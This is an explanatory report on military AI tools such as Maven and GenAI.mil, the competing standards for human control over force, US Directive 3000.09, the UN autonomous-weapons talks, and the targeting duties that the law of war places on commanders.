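# Human oversight, information handling and data privacy in military AI

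## What military AI tools do and how widely they are used

Military AI is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise take human thought, such as spotting a vehicle in drone video, summarising a regulation, predicting when an engine will fail or recommending a target. The US Defense Department's definition of AI is about as broad. It covers any machine that performs a task normally requiring human intelligence, whether a program on an office network or the software inside a weapon, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

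Public debate about military AI has mostly concerned autonomous weapons, which attack on their own and have been the subject of years of United Nations talks. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) argue in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that this focus has overshadowed other uses that may matter more. In the US forces, at least, far more people now use AI tools to find documents or draft reports than will ever launch an autonomous weapon.

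In the armed forces, a commander is an officer with legal authority over a unit and responsibility for what it does. Classified information is graded by the harm its disclosure would cause. The US grades, from lowest to highest, are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A clearance is an official finding that a person may have access to information up to a given grade. The newer tools use language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to write new text in reply to requests. Their output is convincing but not always correct, as Vincent (2026) notes in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

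### Three kinds of tool

The most useful way to sort these tools is by what has to happen before a mistake hurts someone.

A lot has to happen before the output of an assistant or knowledge management system affects an operation. A knowledge management system stores, finds and summarises an organisation's own documents, now often through a chat assistant. One example is GAMECHANGER, a US search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, which the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2026), credits with often cutting research from months to hours. If such a tool returns an out-of-date rule on how much fuel a convoy must carry, the error has no effect until a staff officer copies the figure into a plan, a superior signs the plan and the convoy sets out. Several people have a chance to catch the error, but they may have no reason to look for it, because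 the plan looks ordinary and doesn't show where the figure came from.

A decision support system gives a human decision-maker analysis, predictions or recommendations but does not itself apply force. Armed forces have used such systems for decades. The older ones follow fixed rules and always return the same output for the same input. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data, and people often cannot trace how an input led to an output. A system might mistake a warehouse for a barracks, and one person's acceptance of that error may be enough for an attack to go ahead. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software improves the decision, while they report many cases in which it seems to weaken the human role.

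Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. If it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, it attacks the bus. A missile that homes in on a target chosen by a person is not an autonomous weapon by this definition.

These categories describe uses, and the same software can serve in all of them. A program that recognises vehicles can mark them on an analyst's screen or steer a drone into one. A language model that fills in travel forms can also summarise intelligence on a suspected target. It is therefore hard to judge how dangerous an error would be without knowing what a force uses the product for.

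### From sensor to strike

A drone might film a truck beside a barn. The truck could be a rocket launcher under a tarpaulin or simply the farmer's truck. There are six steps between the video and any attack, and the military can use software at each one.

| Step | What people have to settle | Where AI tools enter |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Is there anything in these hours of video worth a look? | A decision support system flags the truck. |
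| Identify | Is it a launcher or a farm vehicle? | A decision support system proposes a label and gathers other images and signals; a knowledge management system fetches earlier reports. |
| Nominate | Should it go forward as a target, and what is the danger to civilians? | A decision support system ranks candidates and suggests weapons; an assistant drafts the paperwork. |
| Approve | Does the commander accept the case for attacking? | Assistants and decision support systems shape the file that the commander reads. |
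| Engage | Who attacks, with what, and when? | A decision support system suggests timing and forces; an autonomous weapon makes its own selection and attacks. |
| Assess | Did the attack work, and is another needed? | A decision support system compares images from before and after; an assistant drafts the report. |

Real procedures are more complicated. Nadibaidze and colleagues list designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving as stages, which are spread over several levels of command and can take a short or a very long time. They stress that the steps usually run in a cycle. If analysts wrongly log the farmer's truck as a destroyed launcher, that entry can be in the data used for the next recommendation.

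With an autonomous weapon, the commander gives approval at activation, before anyone has seen the specific target. That approval covers a type of target within a given area and period. With decision-support software, approval still comes after a specific target has been identified, but the software may already have influenced what people noticed, how they classified it and how highly they prioritised it.

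It is unclear how far this has gone in US practice, because official accounts differ. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that a specialised group still draws up target lists "independent of AI", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). By his account, AI can help to choose when to strike, given the weather and the positions of US and allied forces, which would place it at the engage step. GAO, however, describes the best-known US system, Maven, as detecting and identifying objects in imagery and video, which is work for the first two steps. The accounts are compatible if people make the final selection from material that software has helped to find, though the resulting list would hardly be independent of AI.

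### Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to handle a glut of imagery. Its algorithms identify objects in images and video and direct analysts to unusual activity in near real time. The Maven Smart System, a platform from the US data-analysis company Palantir, grew out of that project. It also combines drone video and satellite images with troop records, logistics and the state of supplies, so that commanders can see it all in one place, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). The government owns the platform and its data, and a contractor operates it.

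The number of people using Maven rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by late September, according to a senior official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The official linked the increase to Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. On 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands covered by its licence, on unclassified, secret and top secret networks. The Coast Guard also wants the system (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, and in March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a programme of record, an established programme with its own place in the budget.

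Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Epic Fury. That is about 342 a day, or one every four minutes. Stanley was promoting the system, and "helped" could mean anything from finding a target to scheduling an aircraft. The rate also doesn't show how long anyone spent on a decision, because many teams work in parallel. But human approval now has to keep up with that overall rate to be meaningful.

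Besides targeting, Maven supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, as quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The 100,000 users therefore include both people whose errors can kill and people who do no targeting, whose worst likely error is sending spare parts to the wrong place.

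### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's general-purpose chat platform, open to service members, civilian staff and contractors. It went live on 9 December 2025. A pop-up on work computers read "I want YOU to use AI", and at least one senior Army official's office wondered whether hackers were behind it, according to Fortune (2026).

The platform launched with only Google's Gemini models. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, the model first developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, were added on 31 August 2026. The Pentagon had also planned to offer Anthropic's Claude, but a dispute over the company's limits on military use ended that plan. All three models on the platform are approved for sensitive unclassified information, and officials plan to extend such models to the secret and top secret networks.

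According to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026), users can chat, upload files, search the web and keep their chat histories. They can also ask questions about their own documents through retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches passages for each question and the model answers from them. Much of the work is routine. Michael gave the examples of job descriptions and an annual report to Congress, and estimated that the report takes five hours of staff time with the tool and 200 without it. Personnel have also built "agents", which are versions of the assistant set up for particular tasks. The number of agents passed 100,000 in spring 2026, and by late June CDAO spoke of hundreds of thousands.

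In June the same office began moving GAMECHANGER's policy search into GenAI.mil and retired the separate application, so the chat assistant and the knowledge management system are becoming one product. To encourage use, a dedicated task force places technical experts in operational units, including the 82nd Airborne Division, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026).

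Before GenAI.mil launched, about 80,000 people in the Defense Department used generative AI. Two months after the launch, the platform had passed one million unique users, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War, though only Congress can change its legal name.) The count reached 1.3 million in May and 1.5 million in mid-June. By the start of July it was almost 1.7 million, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.

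The usage figures reported in September conflict. On 22 September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil at some point (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total. The two figures cannot both be right for the same date and the same definition of a user. The most likely explanation is that Mazol was repeating the July count.

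The total number of users is a weak measure of how much the department relies on the tool. By May the platform had handled 57 million prompts, an average of about 44 for each of its 1.3 million users. Michael said in June that one and a half million people were using AI every day. In September, Mazol estimated that there were about half a million "power users", who use it nearly every day. The smaller number fits the prompt count better, and it is still a very large workforce to train. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for instruction, and there was a waiting list.

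### Beyond the two systems

Maven and GenAI.mil are the most visible of the department's many AI tools. The department reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, according to GAO, which defines a use case as a specific scenario in which someone employs AI. Those that GAO's auditors examined ranged from automatic target recognition to AI agents. The total doesn't reflect how many people use each tool, so one with a dozen users can count as much as one with a million.

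Other armed forces publish less about their systems, and most of what is public concerns targeting. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. Besides Project Maven, Nadibaidze and colleagues examine reported uses of decision support in Ukraine and in Israel's war in Gaza, though they caution that outsiders can rarely establish what part such a system played in any single strike. The Israeli cases include Gospel and Lavender, which journalists say recommend buildings and people, respectively, as targets.

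The use of these tools on this scale, in offices and in targeting cells, raises three questions. The first is what people must understand, and have the time and authority to do, for a decision to be theirs rather than the software's. The second is who may see and keep the information that passes through these systems, much of it about people who never agreed to its collection, and what privacy law requires of the forces that hold it. The third is how rules can govern a system whose models, data and uses keep changing. GenAI.mil, for example, went from one family of models to three in under nine months.

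## What human control over a military decision means

Suppose software has labelled a truck beside a barn as a rocket launcher, and an officer in an operations centre has the file on screen. The officer's force would probably say that a human controls the decision to attack. That claim could rest on any of five facts, which people easily confuse because they usually occur together in ordinary military work.

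A person in the loop must approve each action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches a system that acts unless someone stops it. Both terms describe a person's role in the procedure, and someone can fill that role while exhausted, distracted or badly trained.

Authority to approve an attack is a legal power, which an officer has if subordinates may not attack without the officer's consent. A technician may know the software far better than the officer and still lack that authority.

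Intervening in practice requires a working control, a data link that reaches the weapon and enough time to use them. Even a general with full authority over a missile cannot recall it once the link has failed.

Understanding means knowing enough to judge the proposal. For the truck, the officer would need to know what evidence the label is based on, what else the object could be, how often the software makes this mistake and what the explosion would do to anyone in the barn.

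Responsibility afterwards is about who has to answer if the truck turns out to be the farmer's. It is the easiest of the five to arrange, since a force can name someone on a form in advance. But the nearest human can then take the blame for a system they had little control over, a situation for which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone".

### The rival standards

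The main standards all require more than a person's presence. They differ on what else they require and on whether one requirement can suit every weapon.

Meaningful human control requires people to have enough understanding, time and power over a system to answer for what it does. The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. It wanted to rule out cases where a person presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without really knowing what is being attacked. The standard's best-known advocate today is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, urged states to act now to preserve such control over the use of force.

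The phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't specify what makes control meaningful. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions, both of which a system has to meet. They define the system as the machine together with the people and institutions around it.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If children climb into the back of the truck, that is a reason to call off the attack. A system that would attack anyway fails the condition, even if many people approved the order.

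The tracing condition requires that a system's actions can be traced to at least one person, involved in its design or use, who understood what the system could do and that others could rightly hold them accountable for it. If the engineers knew how the software failed but not how the force would use it, and the officers knew the use but not the failures, there may be no such person.

These conditions are demanding, but a well-designed system could meet both without anyone at a screen when the weapon fires. Having an operator approve every shot does not guarantee that a system meets either. Compliance is also hard to measure, because an inspector can check whether a stop button works but would need extensive testing to find out whether a system responds to moral reasons across the situations it will face. People's reasons also conflict, and the tracking condition does not settle whether the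 commander's or the wider public's should prevail.

The United States has its own standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The standard has no formal or agreed definition, according to the Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. US diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's operating environment.

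The choice of "judgment" over "control" is deliberate too. In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks, the United States argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment, if the operator only pressed a button by reflex to approve the strikes the weapon recommended. It also argued that automation can sometimes carry out a commander's intentions better than manual control. For instance, a homing missile may hit the intended vehicle where an unguided shell would hit the house next to it. This is a reasonable point about accuracy, though it assumes someone chose the right vehicle.

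British policy, set out in the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting limits on it beforehand. The reasoning is similar to the American view that defending a ship against missiles and carrying out an attack in a town call for different arrangements. "Involvement" is a looser word than "control" or "judgment", and on its face it covers someone who does very little.

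Another proposal, "meaningful human command", emphasizes what a commander decides in advance. The Australian researcher Kate Devitt developed it in a paper of that name, first released in 2023. Devitt modelled it on the advance care directive, in which a patient who can still make decisions writes instructions for a time when they cannot. A commander would likewise set down, with time to deliberate, what a system may do in circumstances that move too fast for live decisions. The proposal accounts for the speed of modern weapons, but its value depends on how well the commander foresees those circumstances.

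*Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a study by the research service of the German Bundestag, examines when a person's part in a decision amounts to effective and legally sufficient control. It groups the criteria under information and understanding, predictability, monitoring, effective means of intervention, and attribution of responsibility. It has no separate heading for formal approval of each strike.

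### Directive 3000.09

The American standard comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the White House ordered the Pentagon to update in 2026. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment. It does not require a human in the loop, although many people think it does. It sorts weapons by what is left for a person to do after activation.

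| Class | What the weapon does once active | The person's part | Approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | Selects the targets (roughly, in the loop) | Not needed |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets itself, but lets an operator end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable | Watches and can stop it (on the loop) | Needed, except for some defensive and non-lethal uses |
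| Autonomous | Selects and engages targets with no further intervention by an operator | Activates it | Needed, except for some non-lethal uses |

Strictly, supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. The most important distinction is whether the operator or the weapon selects the targets, which depends on what counts as a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a model of tank does not. An operator who sends a weapon after "those six tanks" has therefore selected the targets, while sending it after "any T-72 in this valley" leaves the selection to the weapon.

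Just Security tests this line with the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm hunts them down one by one, the directive does not make clear whether it is still attacking the group the operator chose.

Three senior officials must all approve the weapon before formal development and again before forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, that it takes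 account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have examined it. By the second review, the developers must have demonstrated much of this in tests. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment can require a new review.

The senior review has broad exceptions. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are supervised weapons that target only objects, not people, if they defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, or if they protect uncrewed vehicles or vessels. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment are also exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

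No class of weapon is banned outright. Just Security says the natural reading is that US forces are not currently authorised to deploy fully autonomous weapons for attack, but notes that the department has not directly said that it doesn't deploy them.

Near its start, the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". This exclusion is its most important line for the tools in this report. The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which covers weapons together with the related equipment they need to be self-sufficient. An aircraft can drop a bomb without Maven, so there is a strong argument that a separate platform which recommends targets is not part of the weapon.

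The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly includes software that finds potential targets, points them out to an operator and ranks the selected ones. If a manufacturer builds that software into a drone, the directive's rules on realistic testing, clear displays and operator training apply to it. If a contractor runs the same software on a server at headquarters and officers send the results to a pilot, those rules may not apply, even though an error could kill the same people.

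Some regulation still applies to the server. The law of war binds whoever orders the attack, and the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in the use of AI generally. But these principles are too general to replace the directive's specific duties. The directive's classes also do not clearly cover newer planning software. Just Security gives the example of AI agents that combine incoming data and propose courses of action to a commander.

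### Is the person who approves each strike in control?

By letting semi-autonomous weapons skip the senior review, the directive gives great weight to an operator's choice of target. Defenders of AI-assisted targeting often rely on a similar thought, which makes a respectable argument when set out in full:

1. No strike goes ahead unless a particular person approves it.
2. A person whose approval is necessary decides whether the strike happens.
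3. A person who decides whether a strike happens controls it.
4. A person who controls a strike can fairly answer for its results.

It would follow that approval of each strike is enough for human control, with responsibility included.

An auditor checking whether someone approved every strike would want to know what counts as approval, because one click might cover a single truck or a list of forty names.

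The approver decides whether a strike happens in the sense that they can veto it, but the veto gives them no control over which options the software lists. If the software never lists waiting until the road is empty, the approver may not think of it.

An officer who decides whether a strike goes ahead does not necessarily control the decision in a meaningful sense. Suppose that software produces a list of 100 targets and has misidentified 10 of them. One officer cannot tell which 10 are wrong and rejects 20 targets at random. On average, 2 of those rejected are mistakes, so 8 remain among the other 80, and the error rate is still 10%. The officer has used real power by stopping a fifth of the strikes, but has not made the rest any more accurate. A second officer recognises 8 of the 10 mistakes and rejects only those, which leaves 2 among 92, or about 2%. Both officers have the same authority,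 but only the second officer's approval gives any information about whether a strike is justified.

That also undermines the inference that the officer is responsible. The officer who rejected at random might fairly answer for agreeing to work that way, but it is harder to blame them for missing a particular error that nothing on the screen revealed. The people who designed the procedure may deserve more of the blame.

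A good reply to all this is that commanders have always approved targets using intelligence they could not check themselves, and nobody concluded that they had lost control of their forces. But a commander can ask an analyst how they know something, the analyst can admit to a doubt, and both know they may have to explain themselves later. The reply holds where software is subject to similar checks, and fails where a system gives a score with no usable account of its basis and nobody on the staff can supply one. A veto still has some value when the commander cannot assess the score, because a person can stop a strike for reasons outside the software's data, such as a phone call about a wedding next door.

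An air-defence battery protecting a base may be set to automatic mode, so that when missiles are seconds away it fires unless the operator stops it. Nobody approves each shot, yet human control may be quite good. The targets are fast objects flying towards the base, the area is small, and the people who switched on automatic mode could have a sound idea of what it would do. They exercise control mostly through that earlier decision and the limits they attached to it. American and British policy could both accept this arrangement, because both allow people to exercise judgment through limits set beforehand. The operator's power to intervene is a weak safeguard, since a few seconds is little time to recognise a friendly aircraft. If airliners start to use the same airspace and nobody reconsiders the mode, control has failed before the operator has to act.

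An officer who approves a machine-made target list has the authority to refuse any name but may have little control over the decision. With 40 names and an hour to review them, each gets 90 seconds. If the file shows a confidence score and a photograph but not the reports behind them, the officer has little basis for disagreeing. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong, may make disagreement rarer still. A shorter list, a link to the underlying evidence and an analyst who can answer questions would give the officer more control than adding a second signature from someone with the same file.

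Now suppose a planner asks a chat assistant to summarise 30 reports about a fuel depot. The summary leaves out the one sentence, in one report, that mentions families sheltering in the depot's offices. The planner drafts an attack, and a commander reads the plan and approves it. Again a person approved the strike, and this time may have thought about it for an hour, but the error occurred earlier, at a stage that nobody regarded as a targeting decision. The planner could have caught the omission by opening the reports, but had no particular reason to do so. Standards for weapons hardly apply here, because the assistant is not a weapon and did not recommend a target.

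The three cases show that approval of each strike is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. Approval is still useful, because it gives the officer with the list the last chance to stop an error. Its value depends on time and evidence, which a force can choose to provide.

### How the UN talks worded it

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a text.

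By December 2025 its working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase reads like a merger of the rival standards, with a British adjective, an American noun and the ICRC's "control" at the end. The draft gave it some content. States should:

- keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
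- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
- prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during use;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

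None of these measures requires a person to approve each attack. They describe control through limits, much like that of the air-defence crew.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* explains that the chair also moved the phrase from the draft's section on existing law to its section on obligations specific to these weapons. The move could suggest that requiring human control does more than restate existing law. By the summer of 2026 the requirement was in paragraph 36 of the draft, and the ICRC (2026) welcomed the measures attached to it as practical guidance.

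The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after heavy last-minute changes. The report still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). But Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening widely supported provisions, and the final version lost its references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also lost a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report relayed by IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The report therefore keeps the principle of human control but drops several of the properties that would let a person exercise it, including predictability and explainability, without which a system's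 recommendations are hard to judge.

Governments also left themselves room to read the principle narrowly. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript of the session. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia called human control important but wanted to leave its "specific forms and methods" to each state, while Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia and Austria could both endorse the same paragraph because it resolves little of this disagreement.

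The report's description of an autonomous weapon differs from the Pentagon's. It covers any combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without human intervention, in a way that results in loss of life. The chair stressed that the purpose of the design is irrelevant. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 instead considers how developers and commanders intend to use the weapon. Just Security writes that the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone but reportedly waits for an operator's final decision. On that account, it could count as semi-autonomous under the directive and as a lethal autonomous weapon under the report's description.

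The new wording might cover some decision support systems. Earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon. The lawyer Aurel Sari points out in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the adopted phrase, components "operating together", is looser. Read literally, it could include a sensor or an analysis program because it can feed data to an autonomous weapon. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed, and Sari doubts whether states intended to widen it. Software that recommends targets only to human pilots would still not be covered.

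In November 2026 the convention's review conference had to decide what to do with the report. According to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign Stop Killer Robots, 98 states supported binding rules by the middle of the week. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) instead describes the 98 as supporting such rules or open to negotiating them. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms.

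Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty and is scathing about the result, describes how the wording changed on the final night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The conference began the week with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases were gone by half past three. The conference settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

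The expert group will do that work in 2027 and 2028. States postponed deciding whether the instrument will be binding until the drafting is complete. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons, so even a binding text might not help the officer who has an hour to read 40 names.

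## What the law of war asks of the person who decides

The officer with an hour to read 40 names already has legal duties, whatever comes of the UN talks. Those duties are the same whether the names come from software, an informer or a captured notebook. The law of war, the body of rules on conduct in armed conflict, places these duties on people. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI concludes from this that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force.

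### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The principle of distinction limits whom and what a force may attack. Lawful targets are combatants and other fighters, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A rocket launcher under a tarpaulin would normally meet this test, unlike a farmer's truck. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the attacker to assume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt.

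Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Stopping a launcher that is about to fire on a town could justify some risk to people in the barn next to it, but destroying the same launcher while it waits for spare parts would justify much less.

Precautions are the practical steps that attackers must take to spare civilians. Article 57 of the Protocol sets them out, and a presentation published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) divides the article into seven components. Each requires something of an officer who uses a decision support system.

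| What Article 57 requires | What the officer needs in the case of the truck |
|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians | A search for civilians as well as for targets |
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful | The evidence behind the label, its age, and how often such labels are wrong |
| Choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm | Options the software may not list, such as waiting until the truck is on an empty road |
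| Refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm | A casualty estimate with its assumptions, including whether it counts people inside the barn |
| Cancel or suspend the attack if the target proves unlawful or the harm excessive | Fresh information after approval and a working link to whoever is attacking |
| Warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit | A view on who would receive a warning and whether the launcher would escape |
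| Where several targets offer a similar advantage, attack the one that endangers civilians least | The alternatives to the top-ranked target |

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances of the time, given both military and humanitarian considerations. The law therefore judges officers on what they knew or could reasonably have found out, not on what emerged later. The article, as Queguiner reproduces it, places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes staff officers. Both the planner who relied on a chat assistant's summary of the fuel depot reports and the commander who approved the plan therefore had a duty to verify the target.

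More than 170 states, including Britain, Germany, Ukraine and Australia, are parties to the Protocol, but the United States and Israel are not. Customary law, which arises from the general practice of states that accept it as binding, still applies to them. According to the ICRC's casebook, customary law contains parallel rules on the conduct of hostilities. These rules also cover conflicts with armed groups, whereas the Protocol deals mainly with wars between states. An American officer and a British officer therefore have much the same three duties. Their governments disagree more about the legal review of new technology.

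### What the officer has to know about the software

Article 57 sets no accuracy threshold, so officers have to judge how much checking a recommendation needs. They need to know how often the system's flags are wrong, and the accuracy a supplier advertises may not tell them. Suppose a system scans 1,000 trucks, of which 10 are rocket launchers. It finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the 990 ordinary trucks, or about 20. The supplier could truthfully call the system 98% accurate. Yet only 9 of its 29 flags are launchers, so an officer who attacked every flagged truck would be wrong about two times in three.

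The officer needs to know what share of flags are correct in conditions like the current ones. That share drops when launchers are rare, and it may drop further once the enemy learns to disguise them as farm vehicles. A confidence score of 94% can substitute for this figure only if testers have confirmed that about 94% of the trucks with that score are launchers.

*Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) summarises a 2023 panel at which the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska asked whether false positives are the same as collateral damage. Legally, they are different. Collateral damage is incidental harm from an attack on a lawful target, and a commander may weigh it against the military advantage. Bombing a farmer's truck by mistake brings no such advantage, so a force can't defend a high rate of mistaken targets in a campaign as proportionate collateral damage.

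The officer also needs to know where a recommendation came from, because a second report is a check only if it is independent. If an analyst wrote "launcher at barn" after seeing the software's label, the report does not independently confirm the label.

Even when a system labels a target correctly, someone must still judge whether attacking it is lawful. Neil Davison of the ICRC told the same panel that a system produces only a technical proxy for a legal judgment. He gave the example of software that recognises the shape of a tank, which does not establish that attacking the tank at that moment is lawful. He also noted that some forces have targeted men of a certain age who carry weapons in a certain area, which is not a lawful basis for attack. A system trained on that practice could identify such men accurately, but every recommendation would repeat the legal error.

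Software can estimate how many people a bomb would kill, but judging whether those deaths are "excessive" under the proportionality rule means comparing lives with military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Dorsey's *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* traces the habit of putting numbers on such questions to the Vietnam War. It also argues that attackers must take constant care and exhaust precautions before and during the proportionality assessment. An officer who goes straight to a low casualty estimate may never consider whether attacking at a different hour would reduce it to zero.

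Relying on a recommendation is easiest to defend when the force has tested the software on similar targets in similar terrain, independent evidence supports the recommendation, and nothing the staff knows contradicts it. The ICRC has become stricter about relying on software alone. In its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a 2024 report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, the ICRC wrote that relying solely on one system's output was "unlikely to satisfy" the obligation to assess all available information. A year later, the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* said that such outputs must not be the sole basis for a legal assessment.

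### Thirty minutes and thirty seconds

Suppose a commander receives a recommendation to attack the truck beside the barn, with a score of 94%, and has thirty minutes to decide. The commander can look at the images, ask an analyst what else the object might be, send a drone for another look, find out whether anyone is in the barn and have a lawyer read the file. The commander can also consider using a smaller weapon or waiting until the truck drives away from the buildings. All of this is feasible, so a commander who spends the half hour on other business and then approves the attack has probably breached Article 57, even if the truck turns out to be a launcher.

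In thirty seconds, the commander can read the label and perhaps ask one question. The commander's legal duties then depend on why there is so little time.

If the launcher is about to fire on a town, a delay could lead to deaths and few checks are feasible. The commander may have to rely on the software's test record and what the staff knows about the area. An attack on that basis could be lawful, even if the label later proved wrong. The ICRC's rule against relying on a single output is hard to apply here, because there may be no other source to consult in time. Even in an emergency, though, if the system is the one that is wrong two times in three and the staff has no other evidence of a launcher, the commander lacks an adequate reason to believe that the truck is a lawful target.

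If the truck is about to drive out of range, the commander risks losing a target. That would be a real military harm, but a smaller one than a rocket hitting a town. Letting the truck go may be the only lawful choice when the evidence is weak.

The thirty seconds may also come from the force's own schedule, with 39 more names in the queue. In that case more checking was feasible, and the people who set the pace chose to do without it. Article 57 applies to them because they also plan attacks. The ICRC recommends "tactical patience", slowing some stages to leave time for thought. Davison has asked whether the law of war sets a speed limit. The law sets no minimum number of seconds, but the duty to do everything feasible works as a variable limit, because a force may not create a shortage of time and then use it to justify not checking.

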